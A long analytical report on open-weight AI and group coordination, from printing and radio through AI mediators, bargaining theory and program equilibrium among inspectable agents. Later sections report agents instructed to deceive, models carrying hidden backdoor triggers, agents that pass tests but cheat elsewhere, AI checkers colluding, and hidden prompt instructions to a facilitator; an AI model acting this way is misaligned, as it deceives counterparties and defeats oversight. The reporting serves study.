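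However, Zhao's *Rethinking "Distance From"* (2023) gives good reasons to doubt this method. Other researchers had used distance from Wittenberg, Luther's home town, to predict which places became Protestant. Zhao found that distance from other cities seemed to predict this about as well. Nearby places resemble each other in many ways, so distance from almost any point can seem to explain something. Distance from Mainz has the same problem, so Rubin's percentages are less certain than they look, although printing may well have helped the Reformation a great deal.

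Zhao's data show how fast printed ideas could travel. Luther's writings had appeared in Basel, at the far end of the Holy Roman Empire, within two months of his protest. Most of his pamphlets that were printed in several cities appeared both within 400 kilometres of Wittenberg and further away, and 83% of these appeared in both areas in the same year. Printers did not need a publisher's permission to reprint them. Naked Capitalism's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015) describes research which found that competition and openness among printers mattered, perhaps most where people had the least political freedom. This research is more relevant to open release than a comparison between cities with and without presses.

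The Reformation relied on local organisers as well as pamphlets. As Rubin describes, the movement usually took hold in a city through a small group of educated priests and scholars, most of whom already held Church positions and could preach to a full congregation. Sympathetic city councils then appointed more of them. Printing helped these groups follow a common programme in many cities at once, and so helped to break up a church that had united most of western Europe. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) makes a similar argument about printing and the English Civil War.

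### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

Radio listeners could only receive broadcasts, whereas a printer could reproduce a rival's pamphlet. Germany in the early 1930s shows how much this difference matters, because control of the radio changed while the transmitters and receivers stayed the same.

German radio was deliberately apolitical until 1929, when the government began to broadcast news that favoured it and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis took over the stations, and he spoke on the radio sixteen times in the five weeks before the March election. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) calculated signal strength in each district from the terrain and the position and power of the transmitters, then compared how the vote changed in places with better and worse reception.

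"Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany" estimates that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%. It also estimates that if radio had gone off the air in January 1933, they would have won 41.0% in March instead of 43.9%. So radio first held the Nazis back and then helped them. The gain in 1933 was modest, and the Nazis had other advantages in that election, including the power to arrest Communist leaders. But radio had this effect in only five weeks, when no more than about a third of households had a set.

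The Nazi regime promoted a cheap radio so that more people could hear its broadcasts. Its radio propaganda increased denunciations of Jews on average. The effect was largest in places with a history of antisemitism, which Adena and colleagues identified using medieval pogroms and votes for extreme nationalists in 1924. In places with a sizeable Jewish community and little history of antisemitism, better reception was associated with fewer deportations and fewer antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper, perhaps because the broadcasts turned listeners against the regime.

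In Rwanda, radio helped people to cooperate in mass murder. During the genocide of 1994, a station called RTLM urged the Hutu majority to kill their Tutsi neighbours and made it clear that the government would not punish the killers. Rwanda's hills block radio signals in an almost random pattern, so Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, could compare the number of people later prosecuted for violence in villages with more and less coverage. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total, to RTLM. Coverage by another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect.

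Many of those 51,000 lived in places with little or no reception. Among members of organised militias, the broadcasts added about 6,000 perpetrators through direct exposure and 16,000 through the influence of neighbouring villages. Among people who killed outside the militias, there was no sign of influence between villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the radio persuaded a few local leaders, who went from village to village and recruited others in person. Prosecution is an imperfect measure of who took part, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the militias' existing organisation amplified the message.

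### Mobile phones and the mobile internet

Unlike radio, phones let anyone with a handset send as well as receive, so they can help rebels plan an attack or a frightened resident report one.

In *Technology and Collective Action* (2013), the political scientists Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres across and found more organised violence where there was mobile coverage. They argued that phones helped rebel groups coordinate and keep track of their members. But some of the difference may be in reporting, because journalists are more likely to hear about an attack if witnesses have phones. Companies also choose where to build masts, so places with coverage may differ from others in ways that affect violence, although Pierskalla and Hollenbach tried to correct for this.

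In *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (2015), Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found that insurgent violence in Iraq fell when new masts brought mobile coverage to an area. They compared the spread of the network between 2004 and 2009 with military records of attacks, which do not depend on journalists. Phones made it safer for civilians to pass on information and allowed American and Iraqi forces to listen in on insurgents.

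The two results may differ partly because the methods did, but both can be true. Phones help rebels more than the state where the state is weak, and the reverse where it is strong. In Iraq, a well-equipped army could intercept calls and was ready to act on a tip within hours. In much of rural Africa, a villager who phoned the authorities might have found nobody able to come.

Phones also affect peaceful protest. In *Liberation Technology* (2020), Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei studied protests across Africa between 1998 and 2012. Lightning damages phone equipment, so networks spread more slowly in places with frequent storms. This let the researchers compare places where coverage differed for reasons that had little to do with politics. Phones increased protest during economic downturns but had little effect in good times. People with coverage responded more to bad economic news and to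 others protesting nearby, and they could use their phones to find out how many had joined in.

In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya combined data on the spread of fast mobile internet with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. On average, people became less satisfied with their government as coverage improved, but only where the internet was uncensored. The effect was larger where the government censored newspapers and television.

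Lower trust does not always harm cooperation. Guriev et al. found that mobile internet made people more aware of real corruption, and corrupt officials are bad at enforcing agreements. But in Europe, governing parties lost votes to populist parties, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Mobile internet seems to have done more to expose problems with governments than to help people agree on what should replace them.

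### Encryption in the 1990s

Strong encryption is the closest precedent for the open release of AI because, unlike the technologies above, it spread despite a powerful government's attempts to control it.

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that scrambled email so thoroughly that intelligence agencies were not expected to be able to read it. American law treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it, but PGP soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years. During that time, his supporters published the program's code as a printed book, because the government would have had much more trouble banning the export of a book. The prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

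In 1993 the government also proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which would strongly encrypt phone calls but give every device a spare key. Two government agencies would each hold half of the key and release it when investigators had legal authority. The chip was the equivalent of a closed AI model, because people would get much the same protection but someone else could access what they said. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could get round the spare-key system, and few people bought the devices. By 2000 the government had removed most of its restrictions on exports.

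Strong encryption became part of everyday cooperation between strangers. It lets customers send card details to a shop they have never visited, and companies exchange contracts without meeting. It also lets drug gangs plan shipments in secret. The police adapted by going around the encryption. In 2020, French and Dutch investigators announced that they had broken into EncroChat, a phone network popular with organised criminals, by planting software on the phones that let them read messages before they were encrypted.

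Comparing open encryption with the Clipper chip helps to separate the effects of openness from those of encryption in general. A shop mainly needs protection from thieves, and Clipper would have provided that as long as nobody stole the spare keys, so online trade might have grown under either system. Unlike Clipper, open encryption also protected people from governments, including foreign ones, and let them check for themselves that the software did what its makers promised. Dissidents and criminals both valued the protection from governments.

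Encryption was much harder to contain than AI is likely to be. Zimmermann wrote the first version of PGP largely by himself from published mathematics, and it ran on a home computer. If he had given up, another programmer could have written a similar program. Few organisations can train a frontier model, so a government has a better chance of preventing a release, but no better chance of recalling one afterwards. Encryption is also mostly defensive, since it can hide a criminal's plans but cannot help to write them.

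### How far the past is a guide to AI

In most of these cases the technology did more for people who were already organised. Luther's supporters had pulpits, and Rwanda's militias had members in every part of the country. African protesters are a partial exception, because phones seem to have helped people follow their neighbours' example without a formal organisation. An AI model that can draft a group's rules, keep its accounts and remind its members of their promises might go further and supply some of the organisation the group lacks.

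Who controlled the medium also mattered, most clearly in Germany, where the Nazis controlled the radio. Nobody controls a downloaded model in that way, but most users will never retrain one, so whoever chose its training data and default behaviour may influence millions of people who believe they are using an independent tool.

Governments often adapted to new technologies, by listening to phone calls, censoring the internet or hacking into devices, and they usually had time to do so. Gutenberg's press was more than sixty years old when Luther began his protest, and the dispute over encryption lasted most of a decade. But open-weight models now follow the best commercial ones within months, so by the time a government has learned to deal with one model, it may already face a more capable one.

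The evidence also has two limits. Researchers study the press and the radio because they suspect that these changed politics, and few study the political effects of inventions like the sewing machine, so the famous cases exaggerate what a typical invention does. Nearly all these studies also compare places that had a technology with places that did not. They show what happened when communication became cheaper or more widespread, but provide little evidence about what would have happened if the same technology had spread under its owner's control. Only the competition between printers and the failure of the Clipper chip come close to a comparison between open and controlled spread.

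The largest difference between earlier technologies and AI is that the earlier ones needed people to use them. Somebody had to carry each rifle, read each pamphlet and answer each phone, so a movement with many supporters had an advantage that money could not easily replace. An AI agent can do some of that work without being persuaded of anything. A popular movement with few members to spare can run agents instead, but a dictator who owns a data centre can run far more, and he no longer depends on the loyalty of the people who used to read intercepted letters or write propaganda. Agents cannot yet stand guard at a roadblock, so for now this applies mainly to work that people do on computers.

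## Which AI tools could help groups reach and keep agreements?

AI could do some of the work of leaders, lawyers and office staff for groups that don't have them. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, published in 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, describes six tools for this, roughly in order of how achievable they seem. Forethought wants developers to favour designs that are hard to abuse, but says it does not yet know which designs those are.

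### Reaching an agreement

Suppose the 200 members of a housing cooperative have to decide how to spend a repair fund. At a meeting, a few confident people would do most of the talking, and someone who knew about a blocked drain might never mention it. In what Forethought calls fast facilitation, an AI system interviews each member privately for a few minutes, maps where they agree and disagree, returns to the people most likely to change that map, and proposes a decision. Members approve the proposal or complain, and the system revises it in response to complaints. Forethought thinks this is fairly feasible for groups of 3 to 300. A member could still cheat by lying or by hiding instructions to the model in an answer. Letting everyone search the record would expose some of the cheating, but members might then speak less freely.

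Some agreements never happen because the people who would make them have not met. For example, two tenants in different towns may not know that they have the same landlord and the same complaint. In background matchmaking, each person's AI assistant builds a private profile of what they want, using whatever messages, searches and chatbot history the person agrees to share. The assistants then search a common registry, which reveals only enough for each side to judge whether to talk. Current models could already do this, although a registry is of little use until many people have joined. Privacy is a harder problem, and Forethought has no settled answer to it. An employer could find union organisers if the profiles were widely searchable, but hiding them from all outsiders would let criminals recruit each other safely.

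Automated negotiation helps people who have found each other but have too much to discuss. For example, two companies might be negotiating a supply contract with forty terms. Each explains its aims to its own AI delegate, which reads the background documents and asks about anything important that is still unclear. The delegates then talk to a neutral AI mediator. One delegate can tell the mediator that its company would accept late deliveries for a lower price, and the mediator can use this without revealing it to the other side. The mediator looks for a deal that both companies would like, and the delegates take the proposal back to their companies and explain its trade-offs.

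People can try AI delegates and mediators now on small matters, such as the office thermostat. For important deals, Forethought thinks the necessary security does not exist yet, and nobody knows how to ensure that a delegate serves its client's real interests instead of just pleasing the client. A mediator that holds everyone's secrets would also be a tempting target for hackers, and whoever secretly controlled it could bias every deal.

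### Keeping an agreement

A designer and a client who disagree about a $400 job will not go to court, because a lawyer would cost more than the job. Knowing this, they may never sign a contract. Cheap AI arbitration would make such small agreements enforceable. Before the work starts, the AI arbitrator reads the contract and both sides confirm it has understood the terms. If a dispute arises, it collects the messages and files, interviews both sides, considers how different people would see the case and gives a decision with reasons. It can then release money the client deposited in advance. Either side can pay a small fee for a second review, or a larger fee to have a human review the decision.

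Models can do basic versions of most of these steps. They are worse at judging conflicting accounts of what happened in the physical world, so Forethought suggests starting with disputes where all the evidence is digital. A dishonest party could forge that evidence, so Forethought proposes an extra penalty when the arbitrator is highly confident of fraud. Courts would also have to recognise the arbitrator's decisions, unless a deposit makes the contract self-enforcing.

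Confidential monitoring addresses unnoticed cheating, which can destroy cooperation between partners such as the two companies that share a software library. They could inspect each other's work, but companies often refuse because inspectors would see their trade secrets. Under Forethought's proposal, both companies hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor reads everything one company holds, asks for whatever seems to be missing, and gives both companies its answers and its confidence that nobody misled it. The operator then deletes the data.

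This is one of the hardest of the six tools to build, because a company could show the auditor convincing fake records. The auditor might eventually need cameras or robots to check the records against the physical world. Early uses could include checking a supplier's labour standards without revealing who the supplier is, but a price-fixing cartel could also use the auditor.

Structured transparency applies similar methods to public institutions. Faults in the Post Office's Horizon computer system led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of British sub-postmasters. Forethought thinks continuously checking internal records against public statements could have prevented this. An institution would deposit its records in a secure system that no person routinely reads. An AI would compare them with press releases, budgets and official reports, and pass serious contradictions to human investigators.

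The basic comparison is possible today, but the more ambitious version would probably need new laws, which many institutions would resist. An institution that expects inspection may also tamper with what it deposits. A hostile politician could use the system to ruin a department whose error rate is normal.

### Finding holes in the rules

Forethought also describes tools that look for weaknesses in charters, constitutions and voting rules. Suppose a nine-person board can fill its own vacancies by a vote of whoever attends. Three members could wait for a poorly attended meeting and appoint their friends. An AI tool could read the charter, work out who would gain from each rule, simulate attempts to exploit the rules, and suggest safer wording.

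The same analysis would show the three members how to take over. Forethought thinks such tools could be very useful if they are transparent and widely available, since a single faction with private access could find weaknesses that nobody else knew about. This is one of the strongest arguments for openness among these proposals, because an open-weight model gives the other six board members the same analysis. But access alone may not protect them. Such a tool is safest to use before the rules come into force, because someone can exploit a loophole in one evening, while closing it may require a two-thirds majority or, for a national constitution, years of campaigning.

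### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiment with AI facilitation is now two years old and used a model that was already dated. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. The system is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could debate under ideal conditions.

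In groups of about five, people privately wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used those rankings in a simulated election to choose a winner. The members ranked several of the statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system revised it, and the members voted again. Each question took about 15 minutes.

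To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers trained one member of each of 75 groups to mediate and offered them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. The machine wrote longer statements, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the machine could outperform an experienced mediator.

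The process also changed some opinions. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage-point gap between the two sides of a question, so a split of 80% to 20% scored 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, but did not change in 75 other groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. It also seemed to rise when the human mediator's statement won, so the method of mediation may have mattered more than the AI.

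Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in those revised after the criticisms. In a later online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the population, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The machine could not check facts, and the assembly heard no experts, so a group that started with a false belief could have agreed on it.

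Some critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted debates designed to produce it. Tessler and colleagues had earlier responded to a similar worry by arguing that people who still disagree can endorse a statement as a fair account of their disagreement.

Later trials have been less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to divide real money, $7,200 in total, among charities after five-minute online discussions. In the main comparison, with 675 people, an AI facilitator did not significantly increase agreement, but most groups already agreed closely, which left little room for improvement. Participants still preferred having the facilitator and often said it made the discussion more inclusive, although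 it did not make members' shares of the conversation more equal.

The AI facilitators also changed where the money went. One version had no instructions to favour or oppose any charity, yet the share for a women's rights charity was 5.5 percentage points lower with it than in groups with no facilitator. Parisi and colleagues think this was partly because the AI repeated unusual suggestions in its summaries, which made the suggestions look more official.

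*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) let AI agents debate for people who were absent. Each agent interviewed its user, remembered the answers and wrote opinions on new topics. Users could correct anything that misrepresented them, but only 8 of 91 had revised an opinion. That might mean the agents were accurate, or that users did not check.

Habermolt also shows how hard it is to write an agreement that is both popular and useful. Two AI judges rated the platform's winning statements at about 1.9 out of 5 for practicality, against 3.4 for statements from a model that had been told to be specific. One judge rated the specific statements much lower for how well they matched users' views, while the other's ratings differed only slightly. A promise to repair the stairs by June will have more opponents than a promise to "improve safety", but the group will be able to tell whether it has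 been kept, which it can't do with the vaguer promise.

### When agents bargain for people

In December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), each person had a $100 budget, and Claude briefly interviewed them about what they wanted. The agents then bargained without consulting anyone and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought a man the same snowboard he already owned. Afterwards, the employees swapped the actual goods.

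Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which the deals did not count. In two of them, it gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Across all four markets, where the median price was $12, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, compared with $38 for Haiku.

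The people who got worse deals did not notice, and participants gave deals by the two models nearly identical ratings for fairness. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. However, the participants were colleagues trading spare possessions, and commercial rivals might press an advantage much harder.

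When models from different companies negotiate, the stronger model does not always get the better deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the expected demand had to agree on a quantity and price with a seller who did not. Among OpenAI's models, replacing GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini lowered the buyer's share of the gains from 37.9% to 35.2%. But Alibaba's best Qwen model did worst as a seller against other companies' models, keeping 27% of the gains, while Google's best kept 48%.

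How patient each agent was told to be had the largest influence on the split, accounting for 90% of the differences that the experiment could explain. However, both agents knew each other's settings, which real opponents would not. Capability mattered more for avoiding contracts that lost money for one side. The weakest models accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the best in none. A group that can run only a small model could avoid many of these mistakes with an ordinary program that rejects any deal below a set profit.

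*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that among open-weight Qwen models, larger ones got better deals than smaller ones, both as buyers and as sellers. Groups that can afford to run only a small model may therefore get worse terms.

### Why some good deals still fail

Even perfect bargaining agents could not secure every deal that would benefit both sides. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves this for a buyer and a seller who each know what an object is worth to themselves but not what it is worth to the other.

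Suppose a woman is selling a used bicycle to a man. The lowest price she would accept and the highest price he would pay are each equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. They should trade whenever he values the bicycle more than she does. Each sends a mediator a sealed offer, and if his is at least as high as hers, they trade at the price halfway between the two.

If both told the truth, every worthwhile deal would go through. But the buyer can lower the price by offering less than his true value, and the seller can raise it by asking for more than hers. When each expects the other to do this, one stable outcome is for a buyer with value v to offer 2v/3 + $8.33 and a seller with value c to ask for 2c/3 + $25.

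| Buyer's value | Seller's value | Buyer offers | Seller asks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $40 | $61.67 | $51.67 | They trade at $56.67 |
| $60 | $40 | $48.33 | $51.67 | No trade, although both could have gained |

They trade only if their values differ by at least $25. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the pair still get 84% of the possible gains.

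A cleverer mediator can't fix this. If one did arrange every worthwhile trade, a buyer with value v would trade with probability v/100. If his value were a dollar higher, he could pretend it was still v and gain an extra dollar whenever they traded. To keep him honest, the mediator must therefore let his expected profit rise by at least v/100 for each extra dollar of value. This adds up to v²/200, or $16.67 for the average buyer. By the same reasoning, the average seller must also get $16.67. But the trades produce only $16.67 per meeting, so somebody else would have to pay the other $16.67.

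The theorem covers every way of bargaining, however intelligent the agents, as long as the two values are independent, each can fall anywhere within its range, the ranges overlap, both people are free to walk away and nobody subsidises them. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best method always secures at least half of the possible gains, and that no higher guarantee is possible.

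Larger markets can do better. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a 1992 method for markets with many buyers and sellers. The market sometimes gives up its least valuable trade and uses those two traders' offers to set prices for the rest. Under this method, nobody gains by lying about what they would pay or accept, and the market loses at most one trade of little value. Matchmaking tools that bring more traders together could therefore reduce the problem more than a better negotiator would.

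AI could also remove some of the secrecy that causes the problem, for example by checking a supplier's costs in its accounts. This works only if the supplier agrees, and AI can't check how much a buyer wants something in the same way because there is no record of it.

AI advice could even stop people from making worthwhile deals. Two neighbours who name honest prices and split the difference make every worthwhile deal. If each asks a model for the most profitable offer, they may get only 84% of the possible gains. Current agents do not always bargain so selfishly. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents worked out what the other side wanted but did not reliably use this to get better terms. When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did slightly worse.

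Forethought accepts that people will sometimes benefit from misleading an AI mediator, and hopes for designs in which opportunities to do so are rare or hard to find. Such designs would help, but anyone can look for these opportunities by testing their own copy of an open-weight mediator.

### What open weights add

All of these tools could run on closed models, and Project Deal did. Open weights mainly give groups more control over the mediator.

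A union and an employer may both refuse to tell an AI company what pay rise they would settle for, but agree to use a model on an arbitration service's own server. They would still have to trust the service. If the employer hosted the model instead, the employer could read the union's secrets or alter the model, and would find it difficult to prove to the union which model was running.

Parties to a contract who host an open-weight model themselves can also keep using the same version. The developer of a closed model may update or retire it while a ten-year contract is still in force, and the new version might interpret a clause differently. The contract can instead name an exact open-weight file, which both sides can test on old disputes before they sign. Later, each side can check a ruling by running its own copy on the same evidence. This works for arbitration, where the sides share the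 evidence, but not for confidential mediation, where each side's information has to stay secret from the other. Any faults in the chosen version also remain, and either side can privately try thousands of wordings of its case until one sways the model. A company that hosts a closed model might notice such repeated attempts.

Groups can also adapt an open model to their own language. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a follow-up on the Habermas Machine, warns that models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who speak other languages or non-standard English. In a simulated election, these errors would misrepresent their votes. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), the iDem project, which uses AI to support democratic deliberation, chose the open-weight model Salamandra because it handles Catalan, Italian and Spanish better.

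An AI mediator doesn't need to be the largest model available. Tessler and colleagues found some evidence that their small, specially trained model did better than Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was given only instructions. They have published their questions and data, so others can train their own mediators.

### When many groups share one mediator

If most groups build on the same few models, they will share those models' faults. Suppose 1,000 housing cooperatives use AI arbitrators that each mishandle 2% of the kinds of dispute they face. If the arbitrators are unrelated, about 20 cooperatives will get any given kind of dispute wrong, and their members can see that other cooperatives decide such cases differently. If all 1,000 use one model, they will all get the same 2% wrong. The average cooperative makes no more mistakes, but the mistakes look like normal practice, and an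 appeal to another copy of the model will probably fail too.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) simulated house sales in which most of the models settled on $225,000, some of them however desperate the buyer or seller was. A small bias in a facilitator, such as the one in the charity experiment, would matter much more if thousands of charitable funds used the same system.

Openness could make this better or worse. A free and capable model attracts many users, and the many models built on Qwen may have inherited some of its tendencies. But open weights let groups retrain a model or choose an unusual one, which is harder if two or three companies supply everybody.

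Choosing a different model may not be enough to preserve the differences between people's opinions. In one debate on Habermolt, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote began with the same phrase, although nearly all the agents had substantial notes about their users. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike. Low and colleagues found more variety when an agent had first interviewed its user about the topic, though they had only 33 such opinions. Asking people what they think may therefore help more than changing the model. For arbitration, a group could run two unrelated models on each case and send the case to a person when the models' decisions differ, but this would miss any mistake that both models make.

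## Do AI agents cooperate when anyone can inspect or modify them?

A mediator can help two groups find a deal, but the AI agents acting for them still have to keep it. If an agent runs on published files, the other side could examine it before agreeing to anything, whereas nobody can look inside a human negotiator to see whether he means what he says. But the agent's owner can also rewrite it, perhaps to break a promise the other side has just checked. Theorists have studied programs that inspect each other for more than twenty years, and researchers have recently begun to test the idea on language models.

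### Programs that read each other

Players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma cannot punish free-riding in a later round. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed that two companies sharing a software library could still cooperate if each handed its decision to a program that could read the other's program. Both would submit the same program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, free-ride."

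The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each company gets 3. If A submitted any other program, B's program would detect the difference and free-ride, leaving A with at most 1. Each program thus carries out its company's promise to cooperate if the other does. Neither company can gain by changing its own program, so the pair is what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. In the library example, that minimum is 1. Inspection can therefore make even an unfair promise believable. For example, the programs could lock in a deal in which B always contributes and A contributes only 40% of the time. A would average 4.2 and B 1.2, and B would still have no reason to withdraw.

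Checking for an exact copy is also fragile. If one company's programmer renames a variable, the texts no longer match and both programs free-ride, even though they differ only in that name. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proposed programs that prove things about each other's behaviour instead of comparing texts. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) extended this to programs with limited computing power.

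Critch and colleagues describe a wary program that searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and free-rides otherwise. When two wary programs are paired, both cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each seems to need a proof that the other will find a proof, and so on without end. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and academics what would happen, around 95% wrongly guessed that both searches would fail.

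This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Suppose a proof system can establish that a statement is true if it has a proof. By the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both programs cooperate". If it has a short enough proof, both programs will find that proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. Anyone can verify this from the code, so the theorem applies and the proof exists, and the programs find it and cooperate.

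The same logic can also produce distrust. Critch and colleagues describe a trusting program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will free-ride. Two trusting programs free-ride on each other, because a proof that both will free-ride is self-fulfilling. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that when a wary program meets a trusting one, the wary program free-rides and the trusting one cooperates. Critch and colleagues suggest that organisations adopt something like the wary rule before they open their procedures to each other.

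A wary program never cooperates with a program that free-rides on it, if its proof system is sound. It is also more likely to cooperate with partners whose code is easy to analyse, because it must find a proof in time before it cooperates. But proving things about ordinary software is very hard. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which people submitted programs that could read their opponents' code. The top three programs ignored that code and played at random.

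### Language models as readers

Language models can often predict what a program will do by reading its code, without a formal proof. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) showed models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% when meaningless text replaced every name in the code. The open-weight DeepSeek-R1 scored about 83% on the scrambled code. Current models are much better at programming, so they would probably score higher.

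Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one open-weight model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Before writing each new version, a copy could read its opponent's previous program. The researchers told some copies to maximise their score without deceiving anyone, some to deceive where it helped, and some only to maximise their score. The deceptive copies exploited the honest ones only moderately. In a simulation where successful types spread, either honest or deceptive programs could take over in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the copies told only to maximise their score always won.

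Most of the programs soon stopped analysing the opponent's code during play and relied instead on the opponent's earlier moves. Simple rules of reciprocity worked well in the prisoner's dilemma. Inspection may therefore matter most at a first meeting, before there is any record of behaviour.

Glass wrote nine strategies in plain English instead of code. In each round, one player could read another's strategy and then either split a sum of money with them or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and decided what the first player's strategy required. Strategies that shared with cooperators and refused exploiters did best, while "always share" and "always keep" came last. However, sharing was cheap, because receiving a share was worth about five times what it cost to give one. Claude also applied each strategy as written, whereas a real agent might publish one strategy and follow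 another.

Agents can also cooperate because they resemble each other. An agent that expects a near-copy to make the same choice has a reason to cooperate, even though its choice does not cause the other's. Suppose the other agent makes the same choice with probability p. With the library payoffs, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3p and free-riding has one of p + 5(1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound.

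*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models would cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma when told how similar the other agent was to them. When told nothing about similarity, all but the oldest model, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. When told that the other agent was 100% similar, six cooperated every time, including all four open-weight models. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of trials, and never cooperated above that level. There were only ten trials at each level.

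If millions of people build agents on the same few open-weight models, many agents will be similar. But the models in this experiment were easy to mislead. Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, and three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. A fraudster could falsely claim that his agent was a near-copy. A true copy needs the same model, compressed in the same way, with the same surrounding software and instructions.

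### What published weights leave hidden

The theory of program equilibrium assumes that a player can work out what the other player's program will do by reading it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from them whether the model will cooperate. People can learn a good deal about the model's usual behaviour by running it on thousands of test cases. But a developer could train a model to cooperate except when its input contains a particular phrase, and testers who didn't know the phrase would probably never discover this.

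The instructions in an agent's prompt also affect how it behaves, and the other side doesn't normally see them. In experiments by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, the honest and deceptive agents differed only in their instructions. Only the deceptive agents regularly wrote code designed mainly to mislead an opponent. Even someone who had studied Kimi K2's weights closely could not have told from them which kind of agent they were about to face.

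Even a full examination of a published model does not show which model is running on someone else's computer. The computer's owner may have fine-tuned the published model or replaced it with another.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can always replace its program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to the other side, the stable outcomes in which neither side randomises its choice of program are exactly those of the original game. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both players free-ride, just as they would if they could see nothing. Partial information can still help if it reveals something about behaviour. In their simulations, programs cooperated more as they learned more about each other. Duclaux and colleagues regard this cooperation as a danger when the programs are AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work.

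Tests fail if an agent can recognise them. An owner can have an agent behave well in every test but cheat in any situation the tests did not cover.

### What hardware can prove

Some processors offer a partial remedy called remote attestation. When a protected program starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the program. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and the manufacturer vouches for that key. The other party can then check the signature remotely and compare the fingerprint with the one it expected. If the protected program also fingerprints the weights and the prompt as it loads them, the chip can sign those fingerprints too.

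Attestation can show that a genuine chip loaded a particular model with particular instructions. It doesn't make the weights easier to interpret, so it doesn't show that the agent will keep its word. It also doesn't show that the agent is receiving true information, that the owner will act on its decisions, or that the owner isn't running a second agent elsewhere to get round the deal. The other side must also trust the chip's manufacturer. The owner has physical access to the machine and could forge the reports if he extracted the secret key.

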